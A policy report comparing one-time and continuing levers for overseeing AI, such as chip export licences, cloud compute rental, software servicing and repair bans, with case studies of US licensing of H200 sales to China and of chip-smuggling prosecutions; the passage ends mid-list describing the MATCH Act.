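# One-time and continuing levers for overseeing AI: chip sales, model releases, cloud access, APIs and power

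## What separates a one-time lever from a continuing one

Governments often try to influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence through the companies' suppliers. An AI developer needs chips, data centres, electricity and sometimes another company's model, and a government or supplier can set conditions on the supply of each. Policy writers call such a point of supply a lever, or a chokepoint if there are so few suppliers that users cannot easily avoid them. A one-time lever loses its direct force when the goods change hands, while a continuing lever lasts because the user needs the supplier's service every day.

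One company buys 1,000 AI chips and installs them in its own building, while another rents 1,000 identical chips in someone else's data centre. A regulator allows both, then changes its mind six months later. The renter can lose its chips the same afternoon, because the data centre's owner can close its account. The buyer loses nothing that day. The regulator can forbid it to buy more chips, but can seize the ones it already has only if they are in the regulator's own country. If they are abroad, the buyer can keep using them.

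Both companies want compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them on their own servers and take requests through an API (application programming interface), which gives customers the model's answers but not its weights.

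A cloud provider rents out compute over the internet, and using chips this way is called remote access. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) judges that rented compute is more than enough for training the most advanced models, but not for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chip to be physically present.

The most important US agency here is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Its main tool is the export licence, a permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer. Under BIS licensing rules, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application. It generally lasts four years and, for physical goods, also caps quantity and value. BIS can also write an end-use control, which requires a licence because of how an item will be used, wherever it goes.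 As Tan points out, selling chips to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

### Why compute, and not data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why governments can oversee compute when they struggle to oversee the other ingredients of AI. Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. By one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and each chip has a measurable speed and memory. Finally, few companies supply the chips. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only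 ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips (GPUs).

The remaining property is excludability. While one party uses a chip's processing power, nobody else can, and whoever has the chip can shut others out, if only by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. Data and algorithms lack this property because once someone has downloaded a file, further copies cost almost nothing, and deleting the original does little to stop others from using it.

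Whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from using it. A sale therefore transfers that power to the buyer, while a rental leaves it with the owner. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, write that chips "can be given to or taken away from specific actors". That is true of chips in a cloud or on a government's own territory, but mostly untrue of chips in a foreign buyer's building.

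Levers on compute, whether through sales or rentals, mainly affect large models. The same article acknowledges that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4.

### The comparison by Heim and Egan

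By 2023, US rules restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting them out. That May, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, described the gap and cited a press report that at least one Chinese company was already using it. In October, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that the gap had an advantage, because exported chips "cannot be retracted", whereas a provider can restrict or shut off digital access at any stage.

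Two months later the same pair turned the point into a table, in a formal comment to BIS. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, made the first clear statement of the contrast, kind of control by kind of control. (Infrastructure-as-a-service is the trade's name for renting out raw computing.) In condensed form:

| Kind of control | Chips sold abroad | Compute rented through the cloud |
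|---|---|---|
| Country | Yes for the first destination, with no direct control over resale | Yes, if providers check end users well enough |
| End user | Limited to the first sale | Possible, if providers keep verifying identity |
| End use | None "at this stage" | Possible, because providers see how much compute a customer uses |
| Later adjustment | None "at this stage" | High: providers can restrict or halt use in real time |

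Heim and Egan qualify their claim with "at this stage", adding in footnotes that a government can still punish a buyer it catches breaking the rules, and that mechanisms built into chips might one day enforce limits on use. Two years later, the bottom row of the table had changed little. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that cloud providers could in principle revoke access in real time, while the conditions on chips licensed for sale to China remained hard to audit once the chips arrived. Nvidia had by then developed software that can report which country certain chips are in, but it stressed that it could not use the software to disable them. Later sections test the rest of the table.

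Some of its entries seem to rate the cloud too favorably. The column for sold chips describes what existed in 2023, while the column for rented compute partly describes what would become possible under a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, in which suppliers verify who a customer is and who owns it. US cloud providers had no such duty when Egan and Heim wrote.

Providers also know less about end use than the entry suggests, because they see only the volume of computing a customer rents. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the most computation a customer could have done. Heim and Egan calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of October 2023, would take at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, a tenant with 1,000 chips would need about eight years. The provider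 can therefore use its invoices to rule out a run of that size on its own machines, but it cannot tell from them whether the tenant is screening drugs or designing a weapon, or whether the tenant rents another 47,000 chips elsewhere. Heim and Egan accept that providers can hardly verify a customer's stated purpose, and that some sell "confidential" computing designed to prevent the provider itself from seeing what the customer is doing.

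### What to ask of any lever

Sales and rentals are only two of the ways in which AI changes hands, but the table turns readily into questions that fit the others. Country and end user come down to one matter, who is using the thing and where. Later adjustment, on the other hand, bundles together two powers that can come apart. A cloud provider can cut a tenant from 1,000 chips to 200 and leave it otherwise alone. Someone who cuts the power to a whole building stops everything in it and cannot pick and choose. That gives four questions:

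- Can the regulator see the use?
- Can it identify the user?
- Can it change the terms?
- Can it stop the use?

The table omits how quickly a lever takes effect, who controls it, and what the user still has after a cut-off. Any of these can determine whether the lever is useful at all.

Contracts are a good guide to how quickly cloud access can be cut off. Under its standard customer agreement (June 2026 version), AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. It can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request. Governments may choose to move more slowly. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access gave data centres with existing Chinese customers above a certain size 90 days to obtain a licence, according to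 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The power to cut off access can lie with the regulator, the supplier or nobody. With rented chips, it nearly always lies with the supplier. Tan cites the Chinese technology company Tencent, which agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. The provider can turn those chips off but US officials can't, so a US order works only as far as US law or pressure moves the provider. Once chips are sold, only the buyer can turn them off, which leaves the regulator with no practical way to cut off access.

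What the user keeps after a cut-off is the easiest of these factors to overlook. AWS normally gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills, but not if AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request. A customer cut off in the middle of a training run could therefore lose its data and its half-trained model. If it had already finished the run and downloaded the weights, it would lose only the use of the machines and could run the model on other suitable hardware. For a regulator worried about one particular model, a cut-off after training may therefore come too late.

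### Revoking, unplugging and refusing

Discussions of export controls often use "revoke" for three different powers. The first is the legal right to withdraw permission. The second is the physical ability to end a use that was previously allowed, which is revocation in the full sense. The third is the power to refuse the next request.

Under its rules, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice". It can also stop a shipment at any stage or order a ship to unload the goods at a port on the way. But the revocation provision gives it no power to retrieve goods that have arrived.

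The difference showed in May 2024, when the Commerce Department confirmed that it had withdrawn "certain licenses" for exports to the Chinese company Huawei (Fortune, 2024). Suppliers' licences ended immediately, according to TechNode's *US revokes licenses for chip shipments to Huawei impacting Intel and Qualcomm* (2024), which drew on a Reuters report. A month earlier, Huawei had launched a laptop that ran on one of Intel's newest processors. Withdrawing a licence could stop Intel from shipping more of those processors, but it could not affect the ones in laptops Huawei had already built.

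A cloud provider, by contrast, can physically disconnect a customer from the start, because the machines are in its building. But it needs the legal right to do this so that the customer cannot sue. The suspension clauses in the AWS agreement provide that right.

Much of the difference between one-time and continuing levers is how often the user must ask the supplier again. Every supplier can refuse the next request, but a refusal has more force when the user has to come back soon. A company that buys chips might return to the seller once a year, while a company that uses a model through an API makes a request with every question, perhaps thousands of times an hour. Refusing the next request stops the API customer's use immediately, but the chip buyer's use may continue for another year.

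### Stock and flow

Even a one-time lever therefore gives some control over a user that has to come back for more. How much depends on the user's stock, which is what it already holds, and its flow, which is what it still needs to receive. Refusing new sales cuts off the flow but leaves the stock. Cutting off a rental leaves a tenant with no chips to use, because it has no stock of its own.

Suppose three companies each need 1,000 chips today and 500 more every year as they grow. One owns all its chips, one rents them all, and one owns 400 and rents 600. Today a government ends both sales and rentals to all three.

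| | The day after | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Owner of 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (67%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Owner of 400, tenant of 600 | 400 (40%) | 400 (27%) | 400 (20%) |
| Tenant of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a company owns S chips, needs N on the day sales are cut off, and needs f more each year, then after t years it can meet a share S ÷ (N + f × t) of its needs. The faster its needs grow, the sooner the refusal of new sales limits it. A company whose needs don't grow is hardly affected, at least until its chips wear out. The formula also assumes that the company doesn't find another supplier or learn to do more with the same hardware.

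Companies can soften the effect of export controls by buying chips in advance and making better use of the ones they have. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for exports to China of the H20, which Nvidia had introduced after an earlier tightening of the rules. The following month, Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of H20s. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its existing high-end chips should last "for a few more generations" of model training. Tencent had put its own needs ahead of renting chips to others, and Lau thought better software could in effect double its capacity for running models.

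An executive on an earnings call has good reason to make a stockpile sound ample, so Lau's account in March 2026 probably deserves more weight. Mo and Kim (2026) reported for Reuters that Tencent's capital spending reached about 79 billion yuan in 2025, barely above the 77 billion of the year before and less than the company had planned, because it could not get enough advanced chips. The two statements are consistent, since the stockpile kept Tencent training while the restricted flow of new chips held back its expansion within a year.

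Stockpiling also shows that users respond to levers before anyone pulls them. Tang and Tran observe that owning hardware is less exposed to policy changes than renting it, so tighter cloud rules could weaken the cloud lever by pushing companies to buy or smuggle chips. Tan reports a related argument for restraint, that the US government could use a cloud cut-off against China quickly but "only once". That may be a little strong, since a government can restore access and withdraw it again. But cloud access is a continuing lever only while the customer keeps renting, and a customer that has lost its compute overnight will try hard not to depend on the same supplier again.

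## Chip sales and export licences: what a regulator can still do after delivery

A seller needs an export licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced American AI chips to a Chinese company. BIS long reviewed these requests under a "presumption of denial", so a seller could expect a refusal unless it had an unusually good case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed this policy for one class of chip, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS now reviews exports of these chips to China and Macau case by case, provided the seller meets a list of conditions.

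A chip belongs to the class if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second with its memory. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

### From the application to the port

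The relaxed policy covers only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first enter the US, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This route helps a regulator because US officials have access to all the chips just before their final export.

An outside laboratory has to test each shipment while it is there. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample it picks from the batch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and exporters who use that laboratory then lose the case-by-case review until they name another. The rule mentions no other kind of revocation.

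Much of the application is about protecting American buyers. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that US customers need. It must also show that total shipments of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of total shipments to US customers. If US customers have bought a million H200s, for example, sellers can send 500,000 in total to China and Macau. This is the only condition that limits how many chips Chinese companies can accumulate.

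The remaining conditions concern the recipient. The seller confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred party will get remote access to them. It describes the recipient's physical security and know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. It also lists any remote customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places, or whose parent companies are. If the recipient rents the chips out, the seller must also verify that the recipient will not, without BIS's agreement, pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name.

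BIS and other agencies then decide. Almost everything they know about the recipient comes from the seller, which got it from the recipient.

### Conditions that end at the border and conditions that don't

| Condition | How long it has to hold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip is below the performance ceilings | Until export | US laboratory, by sample |
| US customers are supplied first | Until export | Seller certifies, BIS can verify |
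| China gets at most half the US volume | Until the application | Seller supplies figures, BIS can verify |
| List of remote users is complete | As long as the recipient rents out the chips | Recipient tells seller, seller tells BIS |
| No military or barred users | As long as the chips work | Mainly the recipient |
| KYC keeps out unauthorised remote users | As long as the recipient rents out the chips | Recipient |
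| Trained weights stay with named users | As long as anyone wants the model | Recipient |
| Chips are physically secure | As long as the chips work | Recipient |

The independent laboratory checks the chip's speed, which is the property least likely to change after delivery. The recipient controls most of the conditions that could fail at any time over the next several years, and it may profit from breaking them. For example, a list of remote users can be out of date within a week if the recipient signs a new customer.

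BIS has promised to "routinely confirm" the accuracy of the certifications by any method it sees fit, which could include visits to the recipient. It can also attach further conditions to an individual licence. But the rule itself sets no timetable for visits or for later reports from the recipient.

### 879,868 approved, far fewer delivered

Export licensing records are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export control law to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868 chips across 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 per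 application.

The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each receive 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each receive another 75,000 from AMD. BIS had marked all of these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

Deliveries followed slowly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The Chinese government was holding up the chips because it wanted companies to rely less on American technology. It began letting some in that August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the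 mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By early November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Both figures come from unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and the larger one is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips, but unofficial sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, or roughly $100,000 a chip. Earlier sales can't explain much of the gap if Kessler was right in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold,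 or the estimate may be too high.

Tens of thousands of licensed chips were probably in use in mainland China by late 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

The chips in Hong Kong also make it harder to say who controls the trade. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS these chips have already arrived. The Chinese government could keep them from their buyers, and for several months it had more control over the H200 trade than BIS, which had licensed it.

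### What BIS can do once the chips are installed

US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. BIS controls re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user within the same country. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for both. If Tencent wanted to sell its H200s to another company in China, it would need a US licence and could expect a refusal.

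Detecting such a sale is harder. BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which its officers visit the recipient to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the right people are using them. But US officers need the local government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and a government that wants its companies to have the chips has little reason to give it.

Even a successful check only tells BIS that something is wrong. It then has to act on people and future supplies, because it can't act on the chips:

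- It can revoke the licence, which stops whatever the seller has not yet delivered. If a buyer has received 10,000 of the 75,000 chips on its licence, revocation stops the other 65,000. On 11 May 2026, when all the approved chips were still unshipped, BIS could have stopped every one of them.
- It can add the buyer to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign companies and people. Suppliers then need a licence to send the buyer American-controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses.
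- It can fine those who broke the rules, or refer them to the Justice Department for prosecution. This works best on people and companies with a presence in the US.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that penalties across all export control cases were eighteen times as high as under the previous administration. The threat of a large fine may well deter an American chip company, which has a lot to lose. It should matter less to a foreign shell company that exists to make a few large purchases and then disappear.

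An approved buyer's status can also change. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military, and the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon's list is separate from the export rules on military users, so a listing does not automatically cancel a licence.

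### Standing permission for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried making permission depend on the buyer's continued good conduct. A validated end user is a buyer with standing permission to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS created a version of this status for data centres in 2024, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described an expanded version.

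An applicant had to report to BIS and meet security requirements for its ownership, staff, suppliers and computer systems, including the strictest level of the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. The company that owned the chips applied. If other companies ran the building or its security, the owner had to name them, and BIS could ask them for written assurances too. Companies in most countries could apply if they were headquartered outside China and other arms-embargoed states, and each successful applicant received its own allowance of computing power.

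This status gives BIS more leverage than a single licence does. The operator of a growing data centre wants its next shipment, so it has a reason to send its reports and keep its security up to standard. If it falls short, BIS can withdraw the status, as it did in 2025 with several foreign-owned chip factories in China. But an operator that had already bought all the chips it needed would have much less to lose.

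BIS never really tested the expanded scheme. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

### How regulators lose sight of chips

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over servers that the American company Super Micro Computer had built with restricted Nvidia chips. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company. Prosecutors allege that the group sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia that served as a front, then moved them to customers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents and dummy servers that the men allegedly used to fool inspectors.

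According to the indictment, they used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Checking serial numbers therefore doesn't confirm that the chips are there. To know that, an inspector would have to open the machines or run them, unless the chips could report their own location.

One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

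Prosecutors valued the scheme at about $2.5 billion, but it's unclear how much of the equipment reached China. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would total $2.5 billion only if each cost several million dollars. Either these were very large systems or the $2.5 billion includes equipment that never reached China.

The case is one of several. In October the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the indictment of a technology company's owner over another set of servers. Between the start of the Trump administration and mid-November, the government charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

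#### Megaspeed

The two departments' joint statement on the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, gives an idea of how long enforcement can take. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the site and interviewed the chief executive.

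The Justice Department then took over the case, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). By 11 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Megaspeed was also not on the Commerce Department's blacklist, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The supplier acted fastest, stopping sales within about a month of the request for records.

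Investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a different suspicion, that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to the chips. If so, every chip could have been in its proper place when the inspectors arrived. An end-use check of where chips are may therefore reveal very little about who is using them.

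#### Estimating the total

Criminal cases include only the smugglers whom investigators caught. The most ambitious recent estimate of the total comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, about as many as the House records show BIS approved.

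SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and concludes that many of the missing chips are in China. Most of its data is available only to paying subscribers, but it has published some supporting trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

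Much of that gap could have an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where a server goes first, and China records where it was made, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears in only one country's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The price is stronger evidence. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about right for one full of AI chips.

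From these statistics, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspect imports in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, drawing 330 to 440 megawatts. The published evidence therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes, and outsiders can't verify that share. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States.

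*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an older estimate of similar size. It cites analysts who believe that over a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia had deliberately made these chips less powerful, so the estimate counts something different from SemiAnalysis's and can't simply be added to it. Both estimates could be wrong by a wide margin, but even a fraction of either would be far more than the servers in any one criminal case.

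### Too few people to look

CSIS argues that BIS lacks the staff, tools and reach to follow chips through global supply chains. It recommends more investigators, better analysis of trade data, and officers stationed in smuggling stopovers such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Neither CSIS nor the government's joint statement on Megaspeed gives the number of BIS officers abroad or of the checks they make each year, so it's hard to say what share of exported chips BIS could inspect, even if every host country cooperated.

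BIS also depends on companies to do much of the checking, and it may be giving them less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed as fines rose. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes the Commerce Department as putting more weight on enforcement and talking less with industry. Higher fines give exporters a stronger reason to investigate their customers, but exporters still need to know how to recognise a front company.

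### The case for refusing

If BIS refuses a sale, it doesn't have to inspect the buyer's data centre, keep track of the buyer's customers or trust the buyer's know-your-customer checks. A refusal is also easier to undo than a delivery, because BIS can still approve the sale later. That is a good reason to wait when officials are unsure about a buyer or expect to know more in a year.

A refused buyer can look for another seller. Prosecutors say US rules barred the sale to China of the chips in the Super Micro case, and that the alleged smugglers got them there through a buyer in a country with looser rules. Barring sales to China therefore means BIS doesn't have to monitor Chinese buyers, but it gives BIS more reason to monitor buyers everywhere else. In November 2026, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and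 Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for many buyers with US headquarters, though suppliers must report its use.

Prices suggest that licence refusals still have some effect. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking about three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain restricted. China's import limits explain part of the rise in H200 prices, but a company paying this much will probably buy fewer chips than it would at the official price.

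Unlike a smuggled sale, a licensed one gives BIS a record of who received the chips, how many there were and where they were supposed to go, so it can at least ask to see them. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is even roughly right, most of the restricted Nvidia chips in China arrived without such a record.

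## Repeat orders, servicing and ageing chips

A seller that can't take its chips back can still refuse the buyer's next order. It can also withhold any spare parts, repairs, software updates or new licence key the buyer needs. How much a refusal hurts depends partly on how fast the buyer's competitors grow in the meantime.

### How far a cut-off buyer falls behind

Suppose two companies each own 10,000 AI chips, and a government stops all sales to one of them. Each year the cut-off company loses a fraction d of its chips to breakdowns, while its competitor multiplies its stock by a factor g. After t years, the cut-off company has this share of its competitor's computing power:

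((1 − d) ÷ g)ᵗ

If each year a tenth of the chips fail (d = 0.1) and the competitor triples its stock (g = 3), the share is 30 per cent after one year and 9 per cent after two.

The world's stock of AI compute could realistically triple in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that it did so in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent estimate of 2.6-fold growth in total capacity in a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

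Estimates of d vary much more. Meta found that 9 per cent of its chips failed in a year, according to *AI's $400-billion problem* in Gulf News. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 30 per cent, based on the 18,688 graphics chips in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At the other extreme, the head of AWS claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Goedecke's blog post on chip lifespans.

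With g at 2.6, these estimates give the following results:

| Chips lost each year | Share of competitor's compute after one year | After two years | Own chips still working after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% | 100% |
| 9% | 35% | 12% | 83% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 49% |

The company falls behind mainly because its competitor's compute grows. Even if none of its chips broke, it would fall to 15 per cent of its competitor's compute in two years.

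Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, partly because newer chips make older ones uncompetitive. But obsolescence shouldn't count towards d, because an outdated chip still works and a company that can't buy a better one will keep using it. The competitor's newer chips are already counted in g.

A cut-off could also raise d, because these estimates mostly come from companies that can get their machines repaired. IBM reported that 2 to 5 per cent of its AI hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. If none of the failed hardware returned to use, IBM would lose 22 to 46 per cent of its AI hardware in a year. A company that was cut off would lose less, since its engineers could fix some faults and take parts from dead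 machines.

### Better software on the same chips

At a 9 per cent failure rate, the cut-off company has 9,100 working chips after a year. If better software has meanwhile doubled the work each chip can do, those chips do as much as 18,200 did before, so the company can do more than it could with its original 10,000.

Its competitor now has 26,000 chips, which do the work of 52,000 with the same software. The cut-off company still has 35 per cent of its competitor's capacity, because software that both companies can use doesn't change their relative position.

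Software has to improve by only 10 per cent a year to make up for a 9 per cent failure rate, or by 43 per cent to make up for a 30 per cent rate. Actual gains are probably much larger. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. The cut-off company can't buy the better chips that account for some of that fall, and it may not learn its competitors' unpublished methods. But even a small part of a ninefold gain would more than offset the breakdowns.

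Refusing new sales therefore slows a competitor without taking away what it can already do. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead. It is much less useful to a government that wants to stop a particular use, such as designing a weapon, because better software reduces the computing power that use needs each year, and the buyer can run it on chips it already has.

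### Chip-design software, May to July 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have 80 to 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025).

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to all three, requiring a licence to sell this software to China. BIS had traditionally used such letters to restrict sales to particular customers. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) notes that these letters covered an entire country.

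The suppliers reacted within days. Siemens received its letter on 23 May and restricted access to its software, according to its software chief (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). By 30 May Siemens and Cadence had blocked downloads and updates for Chinese customers. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

Kirkland explains that the letters let Chinese engineers keep using the software already on their own computers but prohibited updates, patches and other services. The loss mattered most to companies designing the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* names Xiaomi, which had just launched a phone processor made with one of TSMC's newest manufacturing processes and would need updates and technical support to design its successors.

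The software would eventually have stopped working too. According to TrendForce, Synopsys's contracts last two to three and a half years, but it issues a new licence key each year. A customer that had renewed in April could have kept working until the following spring, while one whose key expired in June would have lost use of the software immediately. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, only about a tenth of customers would have needed a new key during the halt.

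It ended before most of them did. Synopsys's *Statement in Connection to the Lifting of Recent U.S. Export Restrictions* (2025) says that BIS told the company on 2 July that the restrictions no longer applied. The next day Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support. According to Schnitger Corporation's *US Chip EDA sales can resume in China* (2025), the suppliers had lost over a month of Chinese sales.

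The halt showed that a supplier can stop updates and support within a week, though the yearly key can delay the full effect by up to twelve months. It was too short to show how much damage a long halt would do.

### Foreign-owned chip factories in China

Later in 2025 BIS used a slower method on Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Their plants in China had validated end-user status, which gave them standing permission to receive American equipment. US officials announced in late August and early September that this status would end on 31 December. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them.

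Around the end of the year the US government gave all three companies annual licences for 2026, and the plants kept running. BIS gained no power over the machines already inside them, but a chip factory constantly needs parts and replacement equipment, and its owner now had to seek permission every year. BIS can stop granting that permission by declining to renew a licence, whereas before it had to take away a standing right, and gave about four months' notice when it did.

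### Repairs to chipmaking machines

Chipmaking machines can stay in use for many years, and their makers earn money throughout by servicing them. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing could therefore affect machines that a Chinese factory bought long ago.

US rules already stop American companies from supplying some tools and servicing to Chinese chipmakers. Their foreign competitors can still do so, according to the office of Senator Kim, a sponsor of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill to close this gap. Kim's office says the bill would cut off all facilities run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, and the memory maker CXMT.

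The committee version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works in stages:

- Within 90 days, US agencies identify the equipment that China can't make well in large quantities, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
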